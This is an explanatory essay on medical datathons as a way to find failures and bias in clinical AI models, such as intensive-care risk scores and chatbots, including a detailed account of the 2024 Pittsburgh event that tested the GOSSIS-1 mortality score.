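# Datathons as a way to find failures in clinical AI models

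## What a datathon is and how it came to test clinical AI

A datathon is a short event, usually one to three days long, where clinicians and data analysts work in small teams on health data that the organisers supply. A group of doctors and engineers around the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) coined the word from "data" and "hackathon". Aboab, Celi and colleagues (2016) explain in *A “datathon” model to support cross-disciplinary collaboration* that they did so partly because "hackathon" may put some people off. Most medical datathons ask teams to answer a clinical question or to build a model that predicts something about patients. In recent years, some organisers have instead given teams a clinical AI model, one that hospitals use or might use in patient care, and asked them what is wrong with it.

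Datathons are closely related to hackathons, but a datathon team produces an analysis, while a hackathon team produces a product or an early version of one. *Crowdsourcing Knowledge Discovery and Innovations in Medicine* (Celi, Ippolito and colleagues, 2014) describes hackathons lasting 24 to 48 hours, in which people pitch problems and build prototypes. At one such event, a Ugandan paediatrician who was worried about newborn deaths from poor resuscitation worked with an engineer, another clinician and an entrepreneur to make a prototype device that later went into field trials.

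A prediction challenge gives all participants the same dataset, usually for weeks or months, and ranks the submitted models by how well they predict. Some prediction challenges are called datathons, including the 2020 Women in Data Science Datathon. According to WiDS Worldwide, it supplied data on more than 130,000 intensive-care visits and asked for models that predict survival.

Participants at a red-teaming event try to make a model produce something harmful, false or biased. Datathon teams mostly look for patterns of error across the records of many past patients. The distinction is less clear for chatbots, since the usual way to examine a chatbot is also to send it prompts.

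### What a team needs in order to test a model

Clinical AI models come in two main kinds, and testing each requires different materials. A risk-prediction model, which doctors usually call a risk score, uses a patient's recorded data, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results, to estimate the probability of some outcome, often death in hospital. To test one, a team needs a table with a row for each patient's stay, showing the model's prediction, what then happened to the patient, and the characteristics the team wants to group patients by. The team doesn't need the model itself. The records are hard to get because they are private, so some organisers supply synthetic data, artificial records that resemble real ones without describing real patients.

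A large language model (LLM) generates text in answer to a prompt, and it is the basis of medical chatbots and of tools that summarise doctors' notes. A team can test an LLM by sending it prompts, without any patient records. MIT Critical Data's *Open the Black Box*, the programme for a 2026 workshop day, asks each group for two laptops signed in to two different chatbots, and for somebody with clinical knowledge. A risk score can be checked against recorded deaths, but a chatbot's advice has no recorded right answer, so someone has to compare it with what a competent clinician would say or with a published guideline. To avoid judging each answer this way, developers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test cases with a scoring rule. Benchmarks let them compare models or versions, but cover only the cases that somebody thought to write down.

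The basic checks for risk scores are older and more exact. Discrimination is how well a score ranks patients who have the outcome above those who do not. It is usually measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). If the outcome is death, the AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who lived. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Calibration is how closely the predicted probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. For example, about one in five patients with a predicted 20% risk of death should die.

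A score can do well on discrimination and badly on calibration. Suppose four out of ten patients die, and a score had given each of those four a 20% risk of death and each of the six survivors 5%. Everyone who died ranked above everyone who lived, so the AUROC is 1. But the predictions add up to only 1.1 deaths (four times 0.20 plus six times 0.05), so the ratio of observed to expected deaths is about 3.6, when a well-calibrated score would have a ratio near 1. (With ten patients this could be due to chance; a real check needs far more.) Whether the error matters depends on how the hospital uses the score. A ward could still use it to decide whom to see first, because the ranking is right, but if the ward sent only patients with a predicted risk above 25% to intensive care, none of these patients would go.

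Averages can also hide errors that cancel out. If a score predicts ten deaths at each of two hospitals, and five patients die at one and fifteen at the other, the overall ratio of predicted to actual deaths is 1. Yet the score predicts twice as many deaths as occur at the first hospital and two thirds as many as occur at the second. Much of the work at a datathon that examines a risk score is therefore repeating the same few checks for different subgroups, meaning patients who share a characteristic such as an age band, an ethnicity or a type of hospital.

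Missingness, the pattern of which values are absent from the records and for whom, is harder to see. A blood lactate value is often absent because nobody ordered the test, and doctors tend to order it when they are worried about a patient, so the gap itself carries information. If doctors test one group of patients less readily than another, a model can treat that difference as a difference in the patients' health. Brown University's *‘Datathon’ convenes high schoolers, scientists, clinicians to solve health care challenges* describes a two-day event in June 2024 where the organisers deliberately built in this problem. They altered data on over 130,000 intensive-care stays to exaggerate existing racial and ethnic biases. Teams then had to work out how missing lactate values and faulty oxygen readings, separately and together, affected predictions of death.

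### From one weekend to more than fifty events

Health datathons grew out of MIMIC, an open database of anonymised intensive-care records from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. MIT's Laboratory for Computational Physiology maintains the database and wanted people to use it. On 3–5 January 2014 the laboratory held an event that *Making Big Data Useful for Health Care* (Badawi, Brennan and colleagues, 2014) calls a "data marathon", at which more than 100 people analysed a version of MIMIC with over 60,000 recorded stays. A conference two days later addressed the concern behind the event, that large medical datasets would only add to unreliable research unless groups shared their data and methods and checked one another's work.

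The next event, in September 2014, ran over one weekend in Cambridge (Massachusetts), London and Paris, with more than 200 participants. Under the rules set out by Aboab and colleagues, clinicians pitched problems on the Friday evening, and each team had to include at least one clinician, one data engineer and one data scientist. Teams worked through Saturday and part of Sunday, sharing code, and presented preliminary results on Sunday afternoon. The Paris organisers preferred teams of exactly three, chose the questions beforehand and scheduled follow-up meetings.

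The format spread quickly. *Promoting Secondary Analysis of Electronic Medical Records in China* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2017) lists eight MIT health datathons between January 2014 and July 2017, with the later ones in Beijing, London, Melbourne, São Paulo and Singapore. JSICM's *Past Datathons* lists another in Madrid in December 2017. By June 2024, Brown University put the total for MIT Critical Data, the consortium that grew up around the laboratory, at over 50. CITI Program's *leo anthony celi bio* gives the number of countries as 25. Celi is an intensive-care physician and MIT researcher who organised many of the events.

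Nearly all of this activity aimed to build something or answer a question, and little of it continued after the weekend. *Healthcare Transformation in Singapore With Artificial Intelligence* (Liu, Ko and colleagues, 2020) classifies the 17 projects at a 2019 datathon, of which nine predicted the course of a disease and three trained tools for automated diagnosis. It also reports that, over the years, about 10% of teams stayed active after the event. That is a low rate for any plan that depends on someone continuing the work. Some of those teams did well, including one from 2018 that used two large databases to test a target range for blood oxygen in critically ill patients and published the result. The MIT group also got better at follow-through. Six of the ten teams at its September 2015 datathon submitted abstracts to a major chest-medicine conference, which accepted all six.

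### The case for mixing clinicians and analysts

Health data can be wrong because of mistyped entries, faulty machines, missing values or poor assessments. Aboab and colleagues base the rule that teams be mixed on the argument that it takes different people to notice each kind of error. A software engineer may spot a fault in how the database stores a measurement, but a clinician is needed to see that a value makes no sense for the patient.

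Pulse oximeters, the clips that read blood oxygen through a fingertip, are the best example. Celi told Trafton in *How to help students recognize potential bias in their AI datasets* that these devices overestimate oxygen levels in people of colour. An analyst who sees only the readings is unlikely to suspect a problem, because the wrong values look like ordinary healthy ones and a search for outliers would not find them, so the team needs someone who knows about the device. It also needs someone who knows which patients are missing from the data. Celi wants teams to ask who reaches an intensive-care unit and who does not, since a model will not work for people who could not get there in time to be included in the records. Hospital staff are more likely than a visiting analyst to know who those people are.

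This is also why the organisers consider local clinicians so important. Bender reports in *Joining the battle against health care bias* that Celi thinks the groups who bear most of the burden of disease should set the research agenda. The consortium's datathons usually run in the host country's language. The consortium also encourages hosts to bring their own data, but Celi told Trafton that some resist because they know they will discover how bad the data are.

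The argument is plausible, and the oximeter case is hard to dispute. But there is little evidence that mixed teams find more faults, and it consists largely of organisers' impressions. Celi says that with the right mix of people critical thinking "just happens", but nobody seems to have compared such a team with, say, a team of analysts using a good checklist. At Brown, a regulatory coordinator from a cancer institute pointed out to her table that the data showed which patients were on ventilators, and the table added that to its model. One of the organisers was delighted, since none of them had thought of it. Her suggestion gave the model an extra predictor but did not reveal a fault.

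The case for datathons depends most on clinicians, who are also the hardest participants to recruit. *First Brazilian datathon in critical care* reports 31 data scientists and 19 clinicians. In Singapore in 2019, 56% of participants had a background in data science and 28% were healthcare professionals. Li and colleagues, who went from department to department in a Beijing hospital to recruit doctors, found that many could not picture what they would do at such an event or how they would work with machine learning specialists. Doctors also have shifts to cover and little professional reason to give up a weekend. A datathon with nominally mixed teams can therefore have only one overstretched clinician per table.

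### From building models to examining them

The change of purpose began with teaching. MIT has run a course on health data since 2016. Celi told Trafton that the teachers realised at some point that they were encouraging students to race towards good performance on data full of problems the students did not know about. Celi's group then looked at 11 courses on AI in medicine. Five had a section on bias in datasets, and only two discussed it in any depth. The consortium now asks participants not to start building a model until they understand how the data were produced, which patients they include, and whether the measuring devices work equally well on everyone.

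From 2023, some datathons made finding faults their main aim. Paddo, Purkayastha and colleagues (2025), in *Innovating Challenges and Experiences in Emory Health AI Bias Datathon*, describe one at Emory University in Atlanta that August, with 112 registered participants. Some teams looked for bias in an intensive-care dataset or in algorithms that read medical images, and others tested ChatGPT on health tasks, so the event already covered both kinds of clinical model. At the Brown event in 2024, teams looked for bias while building their own mortality models. Hochheiser, Klug and colleagues (2025), in *Raising awareness of potential biases in medical machine learning*, describe a February 2024 event in Pittsburgh where teams received a published risk score, GOSSIS-1, and had only to identify possible sources of bias. One of the available datasets was the one that Women in Data Science contestants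 had used to build models four years earlier.

The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) has offered a similar exercise as a workshop, with an introduction to PROBAST, a published set of questions for judging the risk of bias in prediction model studies. MIT Critical Data's 2026 programme shortens the exercise to an hour of chatbot testing and adds a second hour in which participants audit AI tools already deployed in clinics and write recommendations for the institutions that use them.

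When a team builds a model at a datathon, it can score the model on patients the model has not seen, so everyone knows roughly how good it is by the end of the weekend. A team that examines a model instead produces a finding, which is a specific claim that the model fails in a stated way, together with the evidence for it. A finding can be wrong, because a team that checks twenty subgroups will probably see one or two that look bad by chance, and a chatbot may give a poor answer once and a good one the next time. Findings therefore need replication, which means repeating the test to see whether the failure recurs. Aboab and colleagues hoped that follow-up datathons would do this by picking up earlier projects, but somebody has to organise them. The organisers also have not been measuring whether findings replicate; Li and colleagues say that the MIT group judged its events by what participants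 learned and how well they worked together.

MIMIC's history is somewhat encouraging. Celi credits users' complaints for the database's decent structure, and says it took a decade to get there. But the people who heard those complaints also ran the database and could change it. A team that finds a fault in a hospital's risk score or a company's chatbot can't change the system, and usually leaves with only a slide deck. An assessment of datathons that test clinical AI therefore has to establish both whether a day or two is enough to find real failures and whether anyone then fixes them.

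## How an event is prepared and run

Liu and colleagues divide a health datathon into six stages. Healthcare professionals present clinical questions, teams form around them, and the technically trained members extract and clean the data. The teams then test their hypotheses and present the results to judges. If an idea holds up, its team turns it into a research project. These stages begin after the participants arrive, so they leave out most of the organisers' work.

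The preparation is documented most clearly for an event held in Haifa, Israel, in March 2022. The Technion, a technology university, ran it with the neighbouring Rambam hospital and the MIT group. *Building Trust* (Sobel, Almog and colleagues, 2022) describes about six months of preparation for two days of analysis.

### Choosing the question and clearing the data

The Haifa organisers asked Rambam's clinicians for medical questions, each with a dataset that could answer it, and chose four, each from a different department. The teams were to predict bloodstream infections during stem-cell transplants, repeat admissions for heart failure, the severity of Covid-19 in hospital patients, and a baby's birthweight from the mother's characteristics and the birthweights of older siblings. In Singapore in 2019, physicians at a local hospital proposed the questions, and clinical researchers then revised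 them to make sure they mattered and that a team could make progress on them.

An event that tests a model also needs the model's prediction for every patient. The organisers have to check that the data include the information needed to answer the question. For example, a team can't find out whether a risk score works worse for patients who speak little of the local language if nobody recorded which language patients speak.

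All four Haifa datasets were structured data (tables of values such as diagnoses and laboratory results). The organisers preferred these to images and continuous monitor readings because teams had only two days and money for cloud computing was short. This was sensible, but it limited which failures teams could find. If a score is wrong for patients whose main problem appears only in an X-ray or a doctor's note, teams can't tell why from a table of laboratory values. The Singapore event accepted images, and three of its 17 teams worked on them.

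Rambam's epidemiology and IT staff anonymised the records, about two gigabytes for each question. The organisers checked that the institutional review board, the committee that oversees research on people, had approved each dataset, and updated the approval where necessary. Participants signed a non-disclosure agreement under which data collected for and during the event belonged to the hospital. Such a clause is routine at a model-building event, but a hospital could read it as covering a team's findings too, so the organisers of an event that looks for failures should settle beforehand whether teams may publish what they find.

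The organisers then loaded the data in steps. Two weeks before the event, each team logged in to its own machine on a secure cloud service and installed its software. After that, the organisers cut the machines off from the internet and let teams explore data from a small sample of patients. They loaded the full databases one day before the start, and nobody could copy records to a personal computer.

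Preparation can take less than six months. Paddo and colleagues report that the Emory organisers began nearly two months ahead and in that time built new intensive-care and chest X-ray datasets from several hospitals' records, though they had a large team.

### What open, credentialed and synthetic data cost

Organisers without a hospital partner usually choose between open data, credentialed data and synthetic data.

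Anyone can download open data immediately, and most datasets on PhysioNet, the website that distributes MIMIC, are open. The drawback is that model developers can download them too. *Leveraging Datathons to Teach AI in Undergraduate Medical Education* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 event where MDplus, a US non-profit run by medical trainees, gave one group of teams a public set of practice questions for medical board examinations. A chatbot may do well on questions like these because they were in its training text. If so, the test doesn't show how it would handle a new case.

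Credentialed data are real patient records that a person can use only after training and an identity check. For MIMIC, an applicant takes a course in research on human subjects, submits an affiliation (and a supervisor's name, if a student or postdoc), waits for approval, and then signs a data use agreement. MIT (2025) warns its students that the course takes several hours. Approval typically takes one to two weeks, according to PhysioNet's *What is credentialing?*, and PhysioNet doesn't speed up applications. Georgia Tech's *April 16, 2026 BME-Sponsored Biomedical STAR-AI Hackathon* (2026) lists access to open datasets as immediate and access to credentialed ones as taking several business days.

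Every team member needs individual approval, since PhysioNet doesn't allow people to share data within a team. A doctor who signs up a few days before the event probably won't be approved in time and can only watch a teammate work with the data, which a team that follows the rules strictly wouldn't allow. At Pittsburgh, credentialed records were one of three options, and Hochheiser and colleagues report that no team used them.

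The agreements also limit what a team can do with the records. MIMIC's main tables, clinical notes and chest X-rays each require a separate agreement. A team may analyse the data with a language model that runs on its own computer, but may use an outside service only if the service's policy is to retain none of the data. PhysioNet also forbids publishing an individual note or image without the patient's explicit consent, so a team can report that it found a telling case but can't show it.

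Real records also have gaps. MIMIC-IV, which MDplus used in 2023, covers one Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019. A score could perform well on this data even if it fails in small rural hospitals or stopped working after treatment changed in 2020.

Synthetic data remove the wait, and participants don't need to protect anyone's privacy. One of the two main ways to make them is to write rules and simulate patients from them, as Brown University's Center for Biomedical Informatics did for its 2026 event. The centre's *SyntheticRI 2026* explains that a program called Synthea simulates each patient from birth to death. At any point the patient is in a state, such as having untreated high blood pressure, and the rules determine which state comes next. More than 80 modules contain these rules, which are based on clinical guidelines and public-health statistics. The centre matched the simulated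 population's age, sex, race and socio-economic status to census figures for Rhode Island.

A simulated dataset like this one contains no real patients' records, so its only patterns are those that somebody wrote into the rules or that the program produced by accident. The data will include pulse oximeters that overestimate oxygen in patients with darker skin only if a module adds that error. If simulated doctors always follow the guidelines, a team looking for neglected patients will find none. Elizabeth Chen, interim director of the Brown centre, says in Brown University's *Natural Intelligence* that the dataset lets students learn the content and structure of health data before they work with real records. That seems right, and it supports using simulated records for practice, but it gives little reason to trust a fault found in them.

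### Why small groups come out wrong in synthetic records

The other way to make synthetic data is to fit a statistical model, called a generator, to real records and draw artificial patients from it. This can preserve patterns that nobody thought to write down, but a generator can match a dataset as a whole and still lose the relations within a small group.

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 intensive-care stays, 200 of them by patients from one small ethnic group. A risk score gives every patient a 10% chance of dying. This is correct outside the group, where 980 of 9,800 patients die. Inside the group, 40 of 200 die, twice as many as the score predicts. Now suppose a synthetic data generator reproduces the group's share of patients (2%) and the overall death rate (10.2%), but not the link between them. About 20 of 200 synthetic patients from the group will die, which matches the score's prediction,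 so testing the score on the synthetic data won't reveal its error.

A generator can also make an accurate score look faulty. Suppose the score correctly predicts a 10% risk of death for a group of 50 patients, but nine die instead of the expected five. Chance alone would produce nine or more deaths about one time in seventeen. A generator that copies the group faithfully will reproduce its 18% death rate. If the organisers then draw 5,000 synthetic patients from the group, about 900 will die where the score predicts 500. A team would report a large and apparently certain failure, when the only real evidence is four extra deaths. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) explains that ordinary formulas give misleading confidence intervals for synthetic data because they treat it as real observations and ignore the uncertainty in the generator.

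Some published synthetic datasets have under-represented certain patient groups. Bhanot, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *The Problem of Fairness in Synthetic Healthcare Data*, compared real records with synthetic versions from earlier published studies. For each group, they divided the odds of belonging to it in the synthetic data by the odds in the real data, so a ratio of 1 means equal representation. They counted a ratio below 0.8 as severe under-representation. For example, a group that falls from 10% of real patients to 8% of synthetic ones has a ratio of about 0.78. In a synthetic extract of MIMIC-III, they found too few Black patients and far too few patients who died, which makes it harder to test whether a mortality score works for Black patients.

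Synthetic data can also get each group's size right but misrepresent the people in it. In synthetic data based on a US survey of how people spend their time, Bhanot and colleagues found that most age and sex groups had the right share of people, but sleep patterns among those aged 75 and over did not match the real ones. *Synthetic but Not Realistic* (2026) reports a similar result for medical records. All the generators it compares reproduced the distribution of each variable across the whole population, but not in clinically meaningful subgroups, and errors in estimated risk grew when the analysis split patients into groups. Estimates of relative effects were mostly more accurate. A team could therefore get the effect of a risk factor roughly right but a subgroup's death rate wrong, and a calibration check depends on that rate.

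Privacy protection can also distort results. *Analyzing Medical Research Results Based on Synthetic Data* points out that small populations give weaker estimates, and that removing observations to prevent identification can also bias them. *Synthetic Health Data* notes that random noise, another common protection, affects some groups more than others.

Some results are more favourable. *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2025) found that fairness measures differed by less than 0.1 on average between original and synthetic data, and concluded that this was good enough for an audit. But if the measure is a gap between two groups' error rates, 0.1 is ten percentage points, which could easily be larger than the gap a team is looking for. *Analyzing Medical Research Results Based on Synthetic Data* found that results from synthetic data fell within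 the confidence limits of the real results, even for very small subgroups. Those limits are wide when a group is small, so a synthetic result can fall within them and still be far from the real one.

Teams working with synthetic records may therefore find faults that do not exist among real patients, or miss faults that do. Organisers who hold the real records can reduce this problem by running the model on both the real and synthetic records before the event and comparing the results for each demographic group. *Enabling Granular Subgroup Level Model Evaluations by Generating Synthetic Medical Time Series* (2025) describes such a test, in which a large set of real patients from each group is the reference for a synthetic set of the same size. Without this comparison, someone with access to real data has to repeat the team's analysis after the event.

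### Mentors, teams and the working days

The Haifa datathon had 80 applicants, three quarters of them engineers. The organisers accepted 50, favouring those with a medical or biological background or a higher degree. They assigned two competing teams of five to seven people to each question. The clinician who had proposed the question became its medical mentor, and each team also had a senior data scientist. There were 20 mentors for the 50 participants, so no team had to wait long for help.

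A mentor who knows the data well is useful, but if that person built the model or persuaded the hospital to buy it, the team needs a second mentor who didn't. Having two teams work on the same question gives the organisers an easy way to check for coding mistakes. It doesn't protect against chance findings, because both teams are looking at the same patients, so a chance run of deaths would affect both results.

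In Singapore, clinicians pitched their questions and participants then formed their own teams. Emory's organisers put together 13 teams. They asked people at registration about their achievements, failures and sources of inspiration, classified the answers as positive, negative or neutral, and mixed people from the three groups in each team. Participants could still switch teams. There's no evidence that this worked better than making sure each table had a clinician and a programmer. MDplus let participants find their own teammates, and one later complained of finding a team only halfway through the event.

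Teams have less working time than the length of the event suggests. Emory's teams heard about the datasets one morning and submitted their findings around noon the next day. Slow computers can use up much of that time. Haifa started each team on a modest machine with eight processor cores and 16 gigabytes of memory, and provided more on request. At the Toronto Health Datathon, a two-day event where teams share an online platform, participants in 2024 complained about performance and asked for more computing power, according to *Health Data Nexus*. The platform's developers added storage for team members to share code after the 2023 event. Such storage would be useful from the start if a second team is going to rerun the first team's analysis.

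### Two days, three weeks, or both

MDplus ran its 2023 and 2024 datathons online over about three weeks, so that medical trainees in different time zones could fit the work around their courses. The organisers spent the three months before each event recruiting sponsors, mentors and judges. The events cost only $28 per registered participant, mostly for prizes and guest judges' fees. To keep the competition fair for beginners, the organisers excluded senior doctors, industry professionals and experienced software engineers. This suits teaching, but it removes the people most likely to recognise a subtle clinical error or a flaw in the code.

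Only 27 of 53 registered teams submitted a project when given more time, whereas all 17 Singapore teams finished in two days. The comparison isn't quite fair, since people who travel to an event have already committed themselves, and even a short online event can lose participants, as Pittsburgh's did. Help also has to suit the format. Only one MDplus team came to any of the live question sessions in 2023, so the organisers replaced the sessions with an anonymous forum and saw more discussion.

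Yao and colleagues then surveyed participants. Of the 61 people who replied, 57 had enjoyed the datathon and 50 felt better able to draw insights from data. They also rated how familiar they were with several tools after the event and, looking back, how familiar they had been before it. Ratings for Python, which the organisers taught, rose by more than chance would easily explain (P = 0.04), while those for GitHub and Excel, which they didn't teach, hardly changed. Yao and colleagues also report "some evidence of improvement" in R, another programming language, but the P value of 0.83 gives that claim almost no support.

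The survey had no programming exercise, so it didn't test whether participants could do anything new. It also went only to people whose teams had submitted a project, which left out those who gave up. The 61 replies represent 28% of everyone who registered. Emory's survey of 35 participants, in which 97% said they were likely to recommend the event to colleagues, has the same weakness. These figures are useful to an organiser who wants people to come back, but one who wants to know whether participants can find failures could plant a fault in the data and count how many teams catch it.

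Brown's 2026 event combined the two formats. Teams of two to five people worked on the synthetic Rhode Island records from 8 June to 6 July and submitted recorded pitches. The best teams then came to a two-day datathon on 22–23 July to refine their work with feedback from experts and community members. A similar arrangement could suit model testing. Teams would have a month to obtain approvals and search for failures. The clinicians, whose time is scarcest, would need to attend only the final two days, to help decide which failures matter.

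### What judges reward

The Brown Center for Biomedical Informatics' *RI-AI4H Data Challenge + Datathon* gave teams a month to produce "a practical, implementable AI solution". It listed five judging criteria: community relevance and engagement, potential impact, innovation, technical quality and feasibility. The winning and runner-up teams received cash.

The teams built tools, including the runner-up, CATCH, which flags patients with repeated high blood-pressure readings and gaps in their treatment, and CardioEquity RI, which looks for heart patients who may be missing treatments. A member of the CATCH team told Brown University that they struggled to distinguish a single high reading from a persistent pattern, and to work out what they could and couldn't conclude from some of the information. These problems were obstacles to building the tool, but at an event that tests models, problems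 like these could have been the team's main result.

MDplus's judges in 2023 and 2024 considered statistical rigour, along with relevance to the theme, creativity and team diversity. Two of the 2024 finalists examined models instead of building them. One measured how age and gender affected language models' accuracy in clinical reasoning, and the other looked at the risks of giving such models extra training for mental-health tasks. A later rubric that appears online under MDplus's name is less suited to such projects. It gives 10 of its 38 points for practicality and implementation and 8 for the team's capability, and has no category for statistical rigour. The *Judging criteria* for a health data science datathon at the University of New South Wales are better suited to testing models, because they cover data cleaning, the choice of method and whether the code is reproducible.

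A team that needs a failure to win will find one, even if it isn't real. If the judges give points only for the most alarming claim, teams will report high error rates from small subgroups. A good rubric has to let a team score well for a careful test that finds nothing wrong.

### An illustration: two days to test a risk score

In this invented example, a hospital wants to test a score that predicts death during admission. It has records of 30,000 past stays, and its analysts randomly set aside a third of the patients, whose records the teams will not see until the second day. Six teams of five, each with at least two clinicians, test whether the score works equally well across age and ethnic groups, across routes of admission, and for patients with and without missing laboratory tests. Two teams take each question.

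| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Day 1, 09:00 | The organisers explain how the hospital uses the score and how staff recorded the data |
| 09:45 | Each team writes down up to five suspected failures, with reasons, before opening the data |
| 10:45 | Teams check that they can reproduce the score's known overall AUROC and the hospital's death rate |
| 11:30 | Teams test their suspicions and keep a list of every subgroup they examine |
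| 16:30 | A mentor from outside the team challenges its results |
| 17:30 | Each team submits its code and at most two claims, and can't change them afterwards |
| Day 2, 09:00 | The organisers release the remaining records, and each team runs another team's code on them |
| 11:30 | Teams work out what each failure would mean for a patient and write a one-page report |
| 14:00 | Each team presents for ten minutes, including questions |
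| 15:15 | Judges score the reports, and the hospital names a person to receive each one |

The judges award 100 points, none of them for a proposed product or for attractive slides.

| Criterion | Points | What earns full marks |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | 20 | The report states which patients, what kind of error and how large |
| Evidence | 25 | It gives the numbers of patients and deaths, the uncertainty, and every subgroup the team examined |
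| Recheck | 25 | It gives the result from the remaining records, whether or not the failure recurred |
| Consequence | 15 | It explains which decision could change, and for whom |
| Handover | 15 | A stranger could repeat the test from the report and the code |

A team that suspected a failure, tested for it properly and found none can still earn full marks. Its "consequence" score is then based on what the hospital can stop worrying about. The recheck leaves a smaller sample for each day. A subgroup with 60 patients in the full dataset would have about 40 on the first day and 20 on the second, and 20 is too few to confirm any error that isn't very large.

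## Searching an intensive-care risk score for bias: the 2024 Pittsburgh datathon

In February 2024, researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and MIT held an online datathon with much the same task as the invented example. Sixteen people in five teams spent parts of two days looking for bias in GOSSIS-1, a score that predicts whether intensive-care patients will die in hospital. No team found clear bias. Hochheiser and colleagues published an account in July 2025 with enough detail for readers to consider whether the score was sound or the search was too weak to detect bias.

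### What GOSSIS-1 is for

GOSSIS stands for Global Open Source Severity of Illness Score. Hospitals use scores like this mainly to compare their results with those of other hospitals. If the score is accurate, a ratio of observed to expected deaths well above 1 may mean that something is wrong with a hospital's care.

The most common score of this type, APACHE, is expensive and centres on American patients, according to MIT News' *A new way to calculate global intensive care unit mortality risk*. Jesse Raffa, who led the development of a free alternative called GOSSIS, says in the article that it's hard to know whether a model built on American patients applies to a patient in Australia. His group built GOSSIS from the 2014 and 2015 records of 131,051 patients at 204 American hospitals and 249,229 patients at 162 hospitals in Australia and New Zealand.

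GOSSIS-1 is a logistic regression. It multiplies each fact about a patient by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability of death, each x is a fact about the patient, and each b is a weight that software estimated from past patients. A total of 0 means a 50% risk, and a total of −2 means about 12%. The facts come from the first 24 hours of intensive care and include age, diagnosis, long-term illnesses, vital signs and laboratory results. *GOSSIS-1-eICU* (Raffa, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) describes how the developers converted the day's highest and lowest values into a midpoint and a range, so a heart rate that varied between 80 and 120 becomes a midpoint of 100 and a range of 40. The software estimates any missing values.

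The formula doesn't use ethnicity, although the developers' records include it. Two patients with the same measurements therefore get the same predicted risk whatever their ethnicity, but the score can still overestimate or underestimate deaths in an ethnic group as a whole. Fitting an ordinary logistic regression makes the number of predicted deaths equal the number of actual deaths among all the training patients, and within any group that has its own yes-or-no term in the formula, but not necessarily within a group that the formula leaves out.

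Raffa and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.904 and an observed-to-expected ratio of 0.992 for 39,318 American patients held out of the training data. These are very good results, but they are averages. The calibration of older intensive-care scores has differed systematically between ethnic groups in American records, so there was good reason to check this one.

### Seven hours of working time

The event lasted about 28 hours, including the night. On the first day, participants heard talks about the score, its data and bias in machine learning, then started work at 1 p.m. The second day began with an hour of talks, followed by three hours of open work time. If the first afternoon ended at 5 p.m., each team had about seven hours to work, plus any time its members put in that evening.

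Twenty-six people registered, and the organisers put them into four teams of five and one of six. Ten never took part or dropped out, leaving 16 participants. (The preprint that Hochheiser and colleagues posted in November 2024 gives only the figure of 16, so the size of the loss is clear only from the journal version.) Although nine of the 16 had a clinical background, only three of the five teams had both clinicians and informaticians, who specialise in health data and computing. Another team consisted of two clinicians, and the fifth had shrunk to a single informatician.

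Teams could choose between three datasets. The first was the data from the 2020 Women in Data Science contest. *WiDS (Women in Data Science) Datathon 2020* (Lee, Raffa and colleagues, 2020) describes this data as coming from the GOSSIS project. The organisers also prepared a version of it that participants could analyse with ChatGPT. The second was a synthetic version of the data that UPMC, Pittsburgh's large hospital group, had used to introduce GOSSIS-1. The third was the American part of the data behind the score, which comes from the eICU database and is open only to people with PhysioNet credentials. Two teams used the contest data, two used the synthetic data, one used both, and none used the eICU data.

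That was a pity, because the eICU data suited the task best. For every patient, Raffa and colleagues supply the score's prediction, the outcome, the patient's ethnicity, a hospital code and whether the developers used that patient's data for training. A team could have excluded the training patients and compared predicted with actual deaths in each ethnic group almost at once.

### PROBAST as a source of hypotheses

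The organisers asked teams to develop hypotheses about bias using PROBAST, which they introduced in one of the opening talks. PROBAST has 20 questions in four groups, covering a study's participants, predictors, outcome and analysis. A reviewer answers each question on a scale from yes to no, and a "no" signals a risk of bias. One question is whether the researchers defined and measured the predictors in the same way for all patients. A team testing GOSSIS-1 could then hypothesise that nurses record some patients' vital signs less often, so that the day's highest and lowest recorded values miss the worst moments. Another question is whether the researchers handled missing data properly, so a team could test how well the score's estimates replace missing laboratory results.

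PROBAST is a good prompt, but it defines bias as a flaw in a study that makes a model look better or worse than it is, whereas the datathon was about errors that put some groups of patients at a disadvantage. None of PROBAST's original 20 questions requires comparing ethnic groups, so a team could answer them all without finding out whether the score works equally well for Black and white patients.

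Four of the five teams used PROBAST's questions to form their hypotheses or present their conclusions, and three stated their hypotheses explicitly. All five examined the score's predictions. Four looked at age, four at ethnicity and four at mortality. Three examined missing data, three calibration, and three the type of hospital or intensive-care unit. Only two looked at sex. Some checks came from just one team, such as those for data-entry errors or for the effect of a long hospital stay before intensive care. One team compared the patients with US census figures.

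None of the teams found a clear instance of bias, but they did report concerns. Only one team used inferential statistics, which estimate how easily chance could have produced a difference. Hochheiser and colleagues summarise the concerns without saying which patients the score fails or by how much, so as summarised they aren't yet findings. The paper's abstract lists them as possible sources of bias and doesn't mention that no team found clear bias. Someone who reads only the abstract will probably think worse of GOSSIS-1 than the results justify.

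### Faults of data, model and care setting

The teams' concerns can be roughly sorted by whether the fault lies in the data, the model, or the setting where patients receive care. The repairs differ for each. A hospital can change how it records data, a developer can refit a model, and a score that fails only in some hospitals may need local adjustment.

| Concern | Teams | Where to look first | What to compare next |
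|---|---|---|---|
| Values may be missing in a biased pattern | 2 | Data | How often equally ill patients in different groups have each test |
| Patients may not represent the population | 2 | Data | The patients in the records and those the hospital treats |
| Calibration differs between groups | 3 | Model | Observed-to-expected ratios, with the uncertainty in each |
| Performance differs between groups | 3 | Model | AUROCs for groups with a similar spread of risk |
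| Performance differs between hospital settings | 2 | Care setting | The same kinds of patient at different hospitals |

Faults can enter the data when somebody takes or records a measurement. In *Global Effort to Overhaul Regulatory Framework for AI Medical Devices*, Borfitz (2026) reports several examples from Celi, who attributes them to studies by MIT Critical Data's collaborators and doesn't say that any came from a datathon.

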